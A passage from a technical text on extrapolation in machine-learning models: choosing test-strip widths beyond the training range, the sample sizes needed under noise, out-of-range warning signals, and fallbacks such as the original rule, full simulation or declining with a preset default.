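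Aguilar and colleagues recommend a strip width of √3·ε/r, where ε is the root-mean-square difference between two candidate functions inside the training range and r is the rate at which they move apart beyond it. At a distance u past the boundary, the candidates differ by at least ru. Averaging (ru)² over a strip of width w gives r²w²/3, so the root-mean-square difference there is at least rw/√3, which equals ε at the recommended width. With ε = 0.071 and r = 0.5, for example, the strip should be at least 0.25 wide.

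This formula assumes that the candidates start to differ at the boundary, which is not true of a staircase. If the data end at 9.1, the floor function and a function that stays at 9 agree on every training input, so ε = 0 and the formula allows a strip of any width. But the two functions also agree from 9.1 up to 10, so a strip that ends at 9.9 cannot distinguish them. For a staircase, the strip must reach past the next jump, and it must include several jumps to check that the spacing stays the same.

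The test's accuracy depends on the number of examples as well as the strip's width. With n examples in the strip and noise of standard deviation σ, the best test is correct with probability Φ(√n·D/(2σ)), where D is the candidates' root-mean-square difference on the strip and replaces ε in the earlier formula. In Aguilar and colleagues' experiments, selection became reliable when √n·D/σ was about 6. For two staircases that differ by 1, with σ = 0.5, this takes nine examples. Testing on a strip remained better than cross-validation as the noise rose from 0.001 to 1.

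Tangsali and colleagues recommend testing warning signals on both ordinary and deliberately altered cases before relying on them, because an unfamiliar input may not raise the model's estimated uncertainty, and the model may still make a large error on a familiar one.

### Returning to the original rule

A warning that an input is out of range is useful only if the system has an alternative to the network's output. Where the original rule is known, software can apply it to any input outside the limits. For rounding, this takes one line of code and is correct however far the input is from the training range. Safety nets for collision avoidance go further by storing the correct advisory wherever on the grid the network is wrong.

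The original rule may be too slow to use every time. Tangsali and colleagues study networks that replace long simulations of airflow and car crashes, and describe using a warning score to decide which designs to send back to the full simulation. To save time safely, the score must catch the bad predictions while flagging few designs.

Where no rule is available, the system can decline to answer. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious system also rejects inputs on which the model would have been right. They add that declining helps only if the surrounding system treats "unknown" as a possible result. A braking controller that gets no answer for a distance of 200 metres still has to brake or keep going, so its designers must choose a default in advance.
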